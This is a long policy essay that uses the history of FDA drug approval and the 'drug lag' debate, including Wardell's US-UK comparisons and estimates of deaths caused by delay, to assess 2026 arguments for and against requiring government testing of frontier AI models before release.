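# What the drug-lag debate suggests about the cost of testing AI models before release

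## How drug approval and AI testing each make a product wait

Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a public authority has accepted the evidence for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied this rule to new medicines in the United States since 1962, and applied a weaker version from 1938. From the late 1960s to the 1990s, critics argued that the FDA was too slow. Medicines were reaching patients in Britain earlier than patients in America, and the critics said this delay, the drug lag, caused deaths, discouraged companies from inventing new drugs and weakened the American drug industry. In 2026 the argument returned, this time against proposals for the government to test the most capable AI models before the public can use them.

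### The 1938 law and thalidomide

In 1937 an untested liquid preparation of sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections, killed more than 100 Americans. Bills to tighten the drug law had stalled, and according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, outrage over the deaths led Congress to pass one. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to file an application with evidence that its new drug was safe. The company did not need the FDA's approval and could begin selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA could extend this period to 180 days to study a difficult case, and it could refuse a drug whose safety tests were inadequate.

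Companies did not have to show that a drug worked. The FDA sometimes asked for proof anyway when a drug was meant for a deadly disease that already had a good treatment, reasoning that an ineffective drug would be unsafe in that case. The law was even less strict about testing. Companies could send drugs to "qualified" investigators for trials without going through the application procedure. The political scientist David Seidman noted in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that practically nobody supervised those trials, even the ones on people.

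Thalidomide was a sedative from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal, sold in more than 40 countries, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA for approval. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month before. She thought the clinical evidence was weak, especially on long-term toxicity. On November 10, as the FDA's 60-day review period was running out, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that this restarted the 60 days without approving or rejecting the drug. Merrell pressed her and her superiors, but she kept asking for better data. By the autumn of 1961 health officials abroad had linked thalidomide to babies born with hands growing directly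 from the shoulders and feet from the hips. Thousands of these babies were eventually born around the world.

A stubborn reviewer and a procedural loophole kept the FDA from approving thalidomide for sale, but hardly anything kept doctors from giving it to patients as an experimental drug. Seidman reports that doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and that about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reported as pregnant, had taken the drug. No law required the doctors to tell patients it was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies born to women who got the drug from American sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy; the FDA puts the number of linked birth defects in the country at 17.

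### What the 1962 amendments added

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mostly about prices. Price controls were dropped from his bill, but the thalidomide disaster built the support that the rest of it had lacked. The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, also known as the Kefauver-Harris amendments, became law that October.

A company now had to prove that its drug was effective as well as safe. The statute requires "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect claimed on its label, and defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. Much of the earlier evidence had rested on doctors' testimonials, which were no longer enough. Congress also brought human trials under federal control. It allowed the FDA to demand animal results before the first human dose, and it required investigators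 to obtain their subjects' consent unless they judged this unfeasible or against the subjects' interests. Automatic approval ended, and the agency now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agreed on a longer period.

Stuart Nightingale (1981), in *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, described from inside the FDA how the process worked under this law:

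1. The company screens compounds in the laboratory and in animals, and picks the promising ones.
2. It sends the FDA a plan for human trials along with the animal results, and waits 30 days while the agency looks at them.
3. It runs trials in three phases. Phase I uses a small number of mostly healthy people to learn how the drug acts in the body. Phase II uses a limited number of patients, to study safety and effectiveness under careful control. Phase III may take in 3,000 patients or more, under conditions close to ordinary medical use. About 90 percent of drugs never get past the first two phases.
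4. The company submits a new drug application with all the results, and the FDA decides.

The third step is the clinical phase, and the fourth is the review time. People who complain about slow approval often treat them as one wait, but they have different causes. During the clinical phase, the company mostly runs experiments, some of which it would run anyway. By the review time, the experiments are largely over and the agency has the file.

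The files that companies submitted grew much longer. Seidman quotes figures from the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were very different drugs, so the comparison is crude. The growth also began before Congress passed the amendments in 1962, the same year as the contraceptive's file, so it is hard to attribute all of it to the law.

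The amendments authorized the FDA to apply the new standard retroactively to drugs that had come on the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Expert panels reviewed some 3,400 formulations, and after years of further analysis and litigation, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective.

### Testing AI models before release

An AI model here is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable available at the time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) describes frontier models as general-purpose, expensive to develop, open to both good use and misuse, and capable of causing risks that spread through society. In pre-release review, a body outside the developer tests the model before the public can use it. The review may be voluntary or required by law.

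In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* reported that CAISI had done 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and cited a think tank's estimate that it had about 30 staff.

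The FDA practices what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which the regulator can require tests and can use the results to veto the next step, such as a launch. They add that the main cost of such a regime comes from the experiments before the decision, because companies test more when they know a demanding regulator will review the results. A voluntary agreement with a developer includes neither power, at least on paper. An "FDA for AI" would need both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed one to Congress in 2023. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, called for one in October 2026.

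The White House briefly considered the idea in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Mythos could find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and had limited access to a handful of partner companies. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on future models with similar powers. He said they should go through a process so that they reach the public "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug." In the same remark, he said the aim was for American AI to lead and be safe at the same time (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

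Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, the former AI adviser, were among those who quickly played down his comparison, Axios reported in *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Two weeks later President Trump postponed signing a draft order that was in fact voluntary. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). He signed a revised order, also voluntary, on June 2.

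### The case against review, link by link

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, draws heavily on drug history. It comes from critics who had already written against an "FDA for Algorithms" in a 2023 paper, which the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* credits to Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. The essay opens with beta blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs whose late American approval, by its account, led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that the public blames FDA officials when an approved drug does harm but hardly notices the people who die while a good drug waits, so officials err towards caution. It also argues that holding back a frontier AI model could do more harm than holding back a single medicine, because the model has many uses at once, in hospitals, laboratories and offices.

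The essay compares the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically stays current. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes the chemistry, the animal studies and every trial. It is not an estimate of how long a regulator takes to review a drug, let alone how long one would take to review an AI model.

The essay does not reject all testing. It supports voluntary tests, and early access to powerful models for people who defend computer systems. Its quarrel is with a duty to wait for permission, and the case against that duty, for drugs and AI alike, rests on four claims:

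1. Review delays the product.
2. During the delay, people who would have benefited go without.
3. Testing and waiting raise the cost of development, so companies develop fewer new products.
4. With fewer new products, the country's industry loses ground to its rivals.

Any harm that review prevents has to be weighed against the harm caused by delay. Thalidomide is the standard example partly because Americans could see the harm in the dozens of other countries that had sold the drug. Most prevented harm leaves no such record, so the essay's complaint that nobody counts the victims of delay also applies to the people a refusal has spared.

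The second claim was familiar in medicine long before AI. Seidman quotes a spokesman of the American Medical Association who thought more people might die waiting for a valuable drug to finish long trials than would be saved by knowing its side effects precisely. For the third, Seidman uses ordinary economics to argue that if developing a drug costs more, companies will develop fewer, and a treatment for a rare disease may never earn its costs back. Uncertainty can also raise costs. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks informal government vetting may be worse, because developers cannot tell what standard their model has to meet.

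Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false. A drug may arrive three years late and patients may lose nothing if an equally good medicine is already available. Companies may introduce fewer new drugs and patients may lose little if the missing ones would not have worked, which is plausible given what the FDA found when it reviewed drugs from 1938 to 1962. And companies worldwide may develop fewer drugs without American companies falling behind, because foreign companies must also satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States.

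That last case shows the difference between two costs that people in the debate tend to mix up. The cost to users is what patients or customers lose while they wait. The competitiveness cost is the loss of a country's industrial or technological position relative to its rivals. Suppose an American company launches a medicine in London five years before it can do so in New York. American patients wait five extra years for it, but the company earns money in Britain meanwhile, and American industry suffers only if the company also moves research or factories abroad, or does less research because of the wait. America could also lose industry without any loss to its patients, if strict rules drove laboratories to Europe but their drugs still reached American pharmacies on time.

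In the AI debate, harm to users and lost competitiveness often appear in the same sentence. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* says European technology regulation has delayed product launches, discouraged investment and left consumers behind. Leaving consumers behind harms users, discouraging investment affects competitiveness, and delaying launches might do either or both. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* moves from the deaths of heart patients to slower progress across the economy. It also warns that approval favors large firms over startups, which is a separate concern because a concentrated industry can still lead the world. Trump's objection in May was only about competitiveness. The beta-blocker deaths, however many there were, cannot support it without separate evidence that American drug companies lost ground to foreign ones.

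## How the gap between American and European approvals was measured

Most of the evidence that Americans got new medicines late comes from one research group. In the early 1970s William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs on sale in Britain with those on sale in the United States. British medicine had similar standards, and Britain was the only other English-speaking country that developed many drugs, but it regulated them differently. *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation* (2002) traces the gap to a British tradition of informal controls without legal force, while the United States relied on a central agency with statutory powers. *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), by Wardell and his Rochester colleague Louis Lasagna, reports that compliance with British drug regulators was voluntary until September 1971 and that nearly all companies complied.

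### Counting the drugs

Wardell listed the new drugs in each field of medicine and sorted them into those available only in Britain, only in the United States, or in both. For each shared drug, he noted which country got it first and by how many years. Acetylcysteine, which thins mucus, came to the United States in 1963 and to Britain in 1965, an American lead of two years. He could then add up each country's leads, in what he called drug-years, and compare the totals.

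*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared new drugs in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries but at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first as to the United States. According to Time's *The Drug Lag*, 21 of 180 new drugs were available only in the United States and 77 had no FDA authorization. Britain's total lead on the shared drugs, measured in drug-years, was twice America's.

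The gap was widest for heart, lung and digestive drugs, diuretics, and antibacterials. There was hardly any gap for cancer drugs. The two countries had about the same number of exclusive cancer drugs, and Wardell and Lasagna saw none that were outstandingly good or bad.

The count of "exclusive" drugs, meaning those available in only one of the two countries, stopped at the end of 1971. Cromolyn, an asthma drug available in Britain from 1968, was therefore counted as exclusive to Britain, even though it reached American patients in 1973. As a result, the category mixes drugs that Americans would never get with drugs that would reach them later. It also doesn't show why a drug was absent. The FDA might have refused it, might still have been reviewing it, or might never have received an application.

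The method understates the lag in one respect. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but the method counts a drug as available once it is approved for any use. Carbamazepine was available in Britain from 1963. The FDA approved it in 1968 for a kind of facial nerve pain, but did not approve it for epilepsy until 1974. Between those years, American doctors could legally prescribe it for epilepsy, at some risk if a patient sued.

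The Rochester group later repeated the comparison for 1972 to 1976 in *Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues, 1978). They counted 82 new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active molecule had never been marketed before. Only 29 percent reached both countries in that period, and 2.4 times as many of these came first to Britain as to the United States. Of the rest, 2.6 times as many were exclusive to Britain as to the United States. The largest medical differences had narrowed, which the group attributed to better American trials and more realistic practice at the FDA, but also to growing caution in Britain, where the government had replaced the voluntary system with compulsory licensing.

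Wardell's *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) gave new totals for nine fields of medicine from January 1962 to March 1979. Three to four times as many drugs had become exclusive to Britain as to the United States, and about twice as many shared drugs had come to Britain first. The separate figures for 1972 to 1976 are a better guide to the trend, because the new totals include the whole of the first decade and so make it look as if little had changed since 1973. Later studies found that some lag lasted at least until the mid-1990s.

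### Which stage took the time

A medicine can reach one country late because human trials start later there, the trials take longer, the company delays applying, or the regulator is slow to decide. Counting drugs does not show which of these caused a delay.

Trials in the United States did start later. Once the FDA had control over human trials, more and more American companies held their first tests abroad. They did this with about 10 percent of their new molecules up to 1969. By 1973 the share was 34 percent, and 50 percent at the four largest companies. Companies were also taking longer to bring these drugs home for further study.

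Measures of review time miss the delay caused when a trial never starts. Wardell, a fierce critic of the FDA, gives an example, though it is only his side of the story. In 1969, he says, the drug company Squibb wanted to run a controlled trial to see whether aspirin prevented deaths in people who had already had a heart attack. An FDA reviewer asked for more data and more animal studies, then for all the world's literature on aspirin, and Squibb gave up. Five years later, the government's medical research institutes began a $16 million investigation of the same question.

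The clinical phase was the longest stage. For 1974 and 1975, Lasagna and colleagues put it at four years on average, followed by two years of FDA review. Wardell's figures for 1976 were six years of trials and two and a half years of review, so trials took about 70 percent of the combined time. The average probably rose so quickly in part because of which drugs happened to win approval that year.

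Part of that time went to repeating trials, because the FDA generally wanted American ones even when good foreign ones existed. In 1977 it proposed that beta blockers with adequate foreign studies should still go through two short American trials. Wardell objected that if a drug was already known to save lives, patients given the placebo in a repeat trial might die just to confirm that. The agency said it did use foreign evidence. Of the 129 applications it had approved over five years for new molecules and close variants, 20 contained foreign clinical data that it considered significant or pivotal.

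In *The Food and Drug Administration's Drug Approval Process*, Ahart (1979) gave a House subcommittee two averages for review time on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The FDA's own average was 34 months for 80 applications that it approved in fiscal 1978. The GAO's average was 20 months. People often quote the higher figure without saying where it comes from.

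The GAO's figure of 20 months and the FDA's figure of 34 months differ because they cover different drugs. The GAO started with the 132 applications that companies submitted in 1975 and averaged the 69 that the FDA had approved by May 1979. This left out the slowest applications, which were still waiting, so 20 months is probably too low. The FDA's figure covers everything it approved in one year, including applications submitted long before. That year was also unusual. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) reports that drugs without much medical advantage took 36 months on average in 1978, compared with 21 to 27 months in the four years before. So 34 months is too high for the decade.

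Both figures are far above the six months in the statute, and the FDA approved only one of the 132 applications that fast. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which then oversaw the FDA, replied that the law let the agency and the company agree on a longer period. The six months also restarted whenever the FDA found an application inadequate and the company sent in significant new information.

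The GAO's auditors found many ordinary management problems inside the agency. The reviewer changed partway through 17 of the 45 applications they studied closely, and companies complained that each new reviewer went back over all the data. Nearly half of the 46 reviewers the auditors interviewed waited for their colleagues to finish before telling a company about a problem, which could waste one to four months. The chemistry and manufacturing section usually took the longest to clear. In a sample of 25 applications, it took 17 months, about nine months longer than the medical and animal studies.

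Europe was mostly faster. For 14 drugs that the FDA considered important, the GAO compared average approval times in six countries:

| Country | Average approval time |
|---|---|
| Britain | 5 months |
| Switzerland | 12 months |
| Canada | 16 months |
| Norway | 17 months |
| United States | 23 months |
| Sweden | 28 months |

If every company had applied in London and Washington on the same day, the average lag behind Britain would have been 18 months on these figures. But 13 of the 14 drugs were available earlier in at least one of the five other countries, by between two months and almost 13 years. An 18-month difference in review time cannot explain gaps of five years or more.

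### What faster review could have recovered

A quick review sometimes does little to shorten the gap, as with the epilepsy drug sodium valproate. France approved it several years before it became available in Switzerland in May 1972. The American manufacturer did not apply until the Epilepsy Foundation of America pressed the FDA to make it do so. The FDA then approved the drug in about five months, in February 1978. American patients had waited nearly six years longer than Swiss patients, and for more than five of those years the FDA had no application to review.

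Prazosin, a drug for high blood pressure, is the opposite case, because its lag came from the FDA's review. Its manufacturer applied to the FDA in February 1973 and to the British authorities two months later. Britain approved it that October, but the FDA took until June 1976. If the FDA had decided in six months, Americans would have had the drug before the British. Cimetidine, an ulcer drug, went through both systems much faster, but most of its lag also came from review.

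| Drug | Available or approved abroad | Application to the FDA | FDA approval | Lag | Lag removed by a six-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prazosin | Britain, October 1973 | February 1973 | June 1976 | 32 months | 32 months |
| Cimetidine | Britain, November 1976 | July 1976 | August 1977 | 9 months | 7 months |
| Sodium valproate | Switzerland, May 1972 | About September 1977 | February 1978 | 69 months | None |

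Wardell thought the FDA could save at least two years without requiring less evidence. At the time, it waited for the complete application before starting its review. He suggested that it read each trial as the results came in, so that only the last studies and the summaries would be left at the end. He estimated that reviewing these would take six weeks. The FDA had been discussing the idea for at least two years.

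That would have helped with drugs like prazosin, but not with valproate, and only a little with a drug whose trials began years late. It is harder to say how much of the earlier delay was the FDA's fault. A company that expects long and expensive American trials has a reason to put them off, so the date of its application depends partly on the rules and partly on how much money it expects to make.

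### The FDA's replies

Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner from 1973 to 1976, accepted that the lag existed but denied that it had hurt patients. He told Time that other countries had no significant breakthroughs that Americans lacked. In a 1974 speech quoted by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, he said that the relevant question was how many new drugs were significant and unique, and that it had never been how many there were in total.

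His successor, Donald Kennedy, published "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1978, and Wardell replied there the same year. According to Wardell, successive commissioners had first denied that the lag existed and then argued that it was unimportant, or even useful because it had protected Americans from toxic new drugs. Coppinger, Peck and Temple were still defending the FDA against the British comparisons in 1989.

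In its April 1980 comments on the GAO report, HEW said, with some justification, that the sample of 14 drugs was biased. The GAO had chosen drugs approved both by the FDA and in Europe, which left out any available only in the United States. It also counted a drug as late if any one of five countries had it sooner, a test that a regulator of average speed would usually fail. The table of average approval times avoids this second problem but uses the same 14 drugs.

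HEW also argued that companies tend to launch a drug in the country where they developed it, so a drug from a European laboratory will reach Europeans first. This must explain some of the gap. But Wardell listed drugs developed by American firms that reached the United States remarkably late. The United States was the 15th country to get the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and the 39th to get cephalexin, an antibiotic. The exact ranks are uncertain (his 1975 book ranks the United States 56th for cromolyn, and his 1979 article ranks it 65th), but even if the rank for cephalexin were off by ten places, HEW's argument would not explain the delay.

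HEW claimed, without giving figures, that the few drugs that truly advanced medicine reached most developed countries within a few months of each other. But the FDA had classed all 14 drugs in the GAO's sample as major or modest advances on existing treatment, and several of them reached the United States years late. HEW could reply that a modest advance is not a breakthrough, and that dispute could not be settled because there was no agreed list of breakthroughs.

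Wardell's count gives every missing drug the same weight, so asking the doctors who had the drugs is a better way to judge what they were worth. Wardell asked specialists at British teaching hospitals what would happen to their recent patients without certain drugs that Americans lacked. For two newer asthma drugs, they thought only a third of the patients would be unaffected and nearly half would have worse control of their breathing. For co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial used for kidney infections, they thought more than half would have noticed no difference. These guesses probably overstate the drugs' value, because the doctors had chosen the drugs for these patients themselves, but they still suggest that a missing drug could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

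Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, admitted that there were few methods or data for measuring a new drug's effect on a whole community. He still argued for having more drugs, because patients differ. Two drugs that each help half of all patients look identical in an average, but if they help different halves, everyone benefits from having both.

The companies clearly caused part of the lag, and valproate is only the plainest example. The FDA sent back 129 of the 132 applications from 1975 for more information, some of them four times. When the GAO asked companies about 20 applications that were still unapproved, they generally agreed with the FDA's criticisms and said that fixing the problems was a low priority because the drugs had a small market. Companies blamed vague guidelines for many of the faulty applications, and one executive described the FDA's requirements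 as "the target moving faster than the bullet." Reviewers complained that the files were disorganized. Both complaints could be true. The GAO attributed only three months of its 20-month average to the companies.

### Why reviewers preferred to wait

The argument that officials err towards caution depends on the victims of delay going unnoticed. In the 1970s even the victims' doctors often hadn't heard of the missing drugs, which made it hard to complain about their absence. Wardell and Lasagna asked physicians in Rochester about twelve drugs, most of them in wide use abroad, and the average respondent had heard of 1.6. Only eight of 21 relevant specialists knew of carbenoxolone, a British drug that healed stomach ulcers.

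A harmful approval, however, could lead to a congressional hearing. FDA officials told the GAO that hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made the agency very cautious and led it to demand more detail from companies. Econlib quotes Schmidt as saying that Congress had held so many hearings to criticize approvals that the agency had lost count. He said "the message to FDA staff could not be clearer": if they approved a controversial drug, they would probably be investigated.

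In 1974 the FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker, for angina, based on 13 published studies. Wardell describes the House subcommittee investigation that followed, in which a consultant to the subcommittee claimed that all 13 studies were defective and the subcommittee accused the agency of breaking the law. He estimates that the approval was at least six years overdue, but he mentions no investigation of the delay.

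Patients who knew what they were missing could push for approval, as the Epilepsy Foundation did with valproate. In 1970 the FDA approved L-Dopa for Parkinson's disease before the usual large trials, reportedly at the urging of congressmen who had the disease. By 1979 FDA officials thought that Congress as a whole had come to favor more approvals.

For most of the 1970s, important drugs did not move through review faster than others, as we would expect if reviewers had weighed the harm of delay. Among applications from 1975, important drugs took 21 months on average and others took 19. This is consistent with reviewers giving little thought to the patients who were waiting. It could also be because important drugs are more likely to be new molecules, which took longer to review than new versions of old drugs.

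Fear of Congress cannot fully explain slow review. Sweden was slower than the United States, even though its regulators did not have to appear before parliament and shared responsibility for their decisions with an expert committee. The FDA's long chemistry reviews are also hard to blame on fear of another thalidomide, since much of that time went to factory inspections and laboratory checks.

There was also a good reason for caution. Wardell noted in 1978 that a drug might go from a few thousand trial patients to several million ordinary ones in its first year on the market, and he thought it natural for a regulator to be conservative about such a step. The FDA could not limit that step by approving a drug for use in hospitals only, as the British could, and it had trouble withdrawing a drug quickly if the company objected. It also learned less about problems after approval, because American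 doctors and dentists outnumbered British ones six to one but sent in about the same number of reports of bad reactions. British officials told the GAO that they could accept smaller trials because they trusted their system for catching problems later.

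## Lives lost to delay and lives protected by it

Nobody records which patients died waiting for a drug or which escaped a harmful one, so anyone comparing the two groups has to estimate the size of both.

### How a delay becomes a death toll

The death tolls in this debate mostly come from one multiplication:

*deaths from delay = lives saved per year at full use × years of delay × share of patients who would have received the drug and had no adequate substitute*

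The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, written by Sam Kazman in 1990, estimates how many people died because of the delay in approving streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots behind heart attacks. About 700,000 Americans a year were hospitalized with a heart attack, and 9 percent of them died there. Streptokinase had cut such deaths by 18 percent, so giving it to everyone would have saved about 11,000 lives a year. The FDA took two years to approve it for injection into a vein, so the paper's estimate is 22,000 deaths.

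Kazman made the same calculation for misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. By the FDA's estimate, these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year. Misoprostol prevented about 94 percent of the ulcers and the review lasted nine and a half months, so Kazman estimated that the delay led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. This estimate is much weaker than the one for streptokinase, which was based on a measured fall in deaths. For misoprostol, Kazman had only a fall in ulcers and assumed that deaths would fall by the same proportion.

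Both sums count every day of review as lost time, as if the FDA could have known that the drug worked on the day the application arrived. They also set the last term of the formula to 100 percent. Kazman admitted that misoprostol might never reach everyone who needed it, and certainly would not in its first months, but he argued that it would have reached its eventual level of use, whatever that was, nine and a half months sooner.

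That is correct if the approval date alone determines how soon patients take the drug. Suppose 10 percent of patients take a drug in its first year, 30 percent in its second, and 50 percent from then on. Launching it a year earlier means it reaches each of these levels a year sooner, and in the long run the gain equals one extra year at 50 percent. The formula should therefore use the eventual share, which may still be far below 100 percent.

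But approval doesn't always determine how soon patients benefit from a drug. The policy analyst Dale Gieringer (1985) pointed out in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that doctors made little use of drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first approvals. In the early 1960s, about 12 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control. After the campaign, in the early 1970s, surveys found 45 percent or more. If most doctors would have ignored the drugs until the campaign, approving them a year earlier would have saved few people.

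Estimates of how many lives a drug saves can also shrink as better evidence comes in. In 1985 government researchers stopped a trial comparing streptokinase with TPA, a newer clot-dissolver, because TPA looked so much better that they thought it unethical to withhold it from anyone. Kazman complained that the FDA's advisers still wanted proof that TPA patients lived longer. But he mentioned in a footnote a recent study that cast doubt on whether TPA was any better than streptokinase. If it wasn't, the wait for TPA caused no deaths beyond those already counted for streptokinase.

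### Practolol and the 10,000 lives

The best-known figure in the drug-lag debate is the 10,000 American lives a year that Wardell said practolol could be saving. This beta blocker went on sale in Britain in 1970 but never reached the American market. Wardell was replying to FDA commissioner Donald Kennedy, who in 1978 had cited practolol as an example of the harm that strict regulation had spared Americans.

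Both men could cite the same trial. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes a double-blind study of 3,038 people who had just survived a heart attack. The investigators had planned for 4,000 but stopped early because the drug was seriously damaging some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Still, significantly fewer patients died on practolol. Nearly all of the benefit was in patients whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart. The investigators thought other beta blockers would probably work the same way and recommended using one of those instead.

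Wardell's 1978 reply to Kennedy cites three trials of practolol and a similar drug, alprenolol. He summarized their results as about 40 percent fewer deaths in the first year or two after leaving hospital. His only source for the 10,000 lives is a written communication of his own from February 1976. A 40 percent cut would save 10,000 people a year if 25,000 of those treated would otherwise have died. That is believable, since the FDA itself estimated in 1981 that timolol, another beta blocker, could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year by preventing deaths from second heart attacks. But Wardell wrote "at least" 10,000, which is the top of the FDA's range, and he assumed optimal use.

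Practolol was an awkward example for both sides. By the time Wardell wrote, Britain had restricted it to injections in hospital, so if the United States had copied Britain exactly, it would also have stopped sending heart patients home with the drug. The FDA had not detected the danger either. Gieringer notes that nobody ever submitted practolol for approval, and that its side effects came to light only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain. In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) criticize the British regulators for letting drugs onto the market knowing that their safety was uncertain, but being reluctant to send out warnings and wanting certainty before they would withdraw a drug.

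Alprenolol suits Wardell's argument better. In 1979 he wrote that Sweden, whose regulators were strict, had approved the drug for heart attack survivors three years earlier. He used those three years, at 10,000 preventable deaths a year, to show how many deaths the delay might have caused.

Later writers dropped the qualifications. Kazman wrote that the FDA held up several beta blockers for a decade, from 1967 to 1976, and used the practolol figure to show the harm. Henninger wrote in *Drug Lag* that beta blockers in general would have saved at least 10,000 people a year, and that Americans had none until 1976. He wrote most of the Wall Street Journal's editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, and in November 1981 the paper ran one under the headline "100,000 Killed." *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opens with beta-blocker deaths drawn from this history.

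The dates behind the supposed ten-year delay are wrong. Wardell's own table of FDA approval dates lists the beta blocker propranolol as approved in November 1967, about two and a half years after it reached Britain. (Gieringer says 1968.) The FDA approved it for angina in 1974 and for high blood pressure in May 1976, seven years after Britain. So the 1976 approval added another use for a drug that American doctors had been prescribing since the 1960s. Wardell also dated the first clinical evidence that beta blockers prevent second heart attacks to 1974, so for most of the supposed delay, British doctors had no good reason to prescribe them for that purpose either.

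The choice of drug also mattered. *Beta Blocker Use After Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a Norwegian trial in which timolol cut deaths by 39 percent among 1,884 patients, and reports similar results for propranolol and metoprolol. Other beta blockers did worse, according to *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*. Sotalol did not significantly reduce deaths among 1,456 patients. Oxprenolol made no overall difference in a trial of 1,103 patients; it helped those who started within four months of their heart attack, but those who started after more than a year did worse than patients on placebo. Wardell's count of missing drugs includes sotalol and oxprenolol because Britain had both by 1974 and the United States had neither, but they probably would not have saved many of these lives.

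The table starts from the popular version of the claim and changes one assumption at a time. The shorter delay runs from the practolol trial in September 1975 to November 1981, when the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors. The two lower shares are the blood pressure control figures, used only as examples of low and moderate uptake.

| Lives saved per year at full use | Years of delay | Share of patients | Deaths from delay |
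|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 100% | 60,000 |
| 6,500 | 6 | 100% | 39,000 |
| 6,500 | 6 | 45% | about 17,600 |
| 6,500 | 6 | 12% | about 4,700 |

Heart attack survivors are already under a doctor's care, so 12 percent is probably too low. On the other hand, propranolol was in every American pharmacy, and doctors could legally have given it to these patients. Wardell quotes a leading cardiologist who wanted doctors to consider it. But many were reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, and the results of a $25 million government trial of propranolol were not due before 1982.

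Gieringer made two estimates of his own for the deaths caused by the delay in approving timolol. He got 4,000 to 5,800 by counting the seven months between publication of the Norwegian trial and the FDA's approval, and 45,000 to 70,000 by counting the seven years since 1974. The longer count starts when there was some evidence for other beta blockers, years before anyone had shown that timolol worked.

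Wardell also estimated how many Americans died for lack of nitrazepam, a sleeping pill safer than older sedatives. Henninger reports the estimate as more than 3,700 deaths over five years, or about 740 a year, and says the drug reached Britain in 1966 and the United States in 1971. But Wardell was still complaining in 1979 that Americans did not have nitrazepam, so it cannot have arrived in 1971. Perhaps the count stopped that year because a comparable drug became available. The estimate also depends heavily on what people would have done if they had had the safer pill. If some of the deaths were suicides, it would have saved only the people who would not have found another method.

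### Gieringer's comparison

Each of these estimates covers a single drug, and critics chose drugs with large benefits. Gieringer tried to cover all drugs and to compare the deaths from delay with the injuries that regulation had prevented.

He began with official American death rates for 11 diseases between 1950 and 1977, and asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of each decline was due to new drugs. Many of them thought exact numbers would be meaningless, so he used ranges. He allowed for declines that had begun before the drugs arrived, then added up the results. He concluded that by 1977, drugs introduced since 1950 were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year for every 100,000 Americans.

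In a population of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 deaths a year. Spread evenly over 27 years, each year's progress in drugs saved another 3,700 to 7,600 people annually. A country that gets every drug one year late is always one year's progress behind, so it loses that many people every year, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. Tuberculosis accounts for part of this, although the main drugs against it date from the 1940s. Without tuberculosis, the range is 32,000 to 65,000 per decade.

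Gieringer then scaled these numbers to the FDA's average review time for important drugs after the reforms of the early 1980s, which was 8 or 19 months, depending on the report. Only his high figures include tuberculosis.

| | Low estimate per decade | High estimate per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from an 8-month delay | 21,000 | 51,000 |
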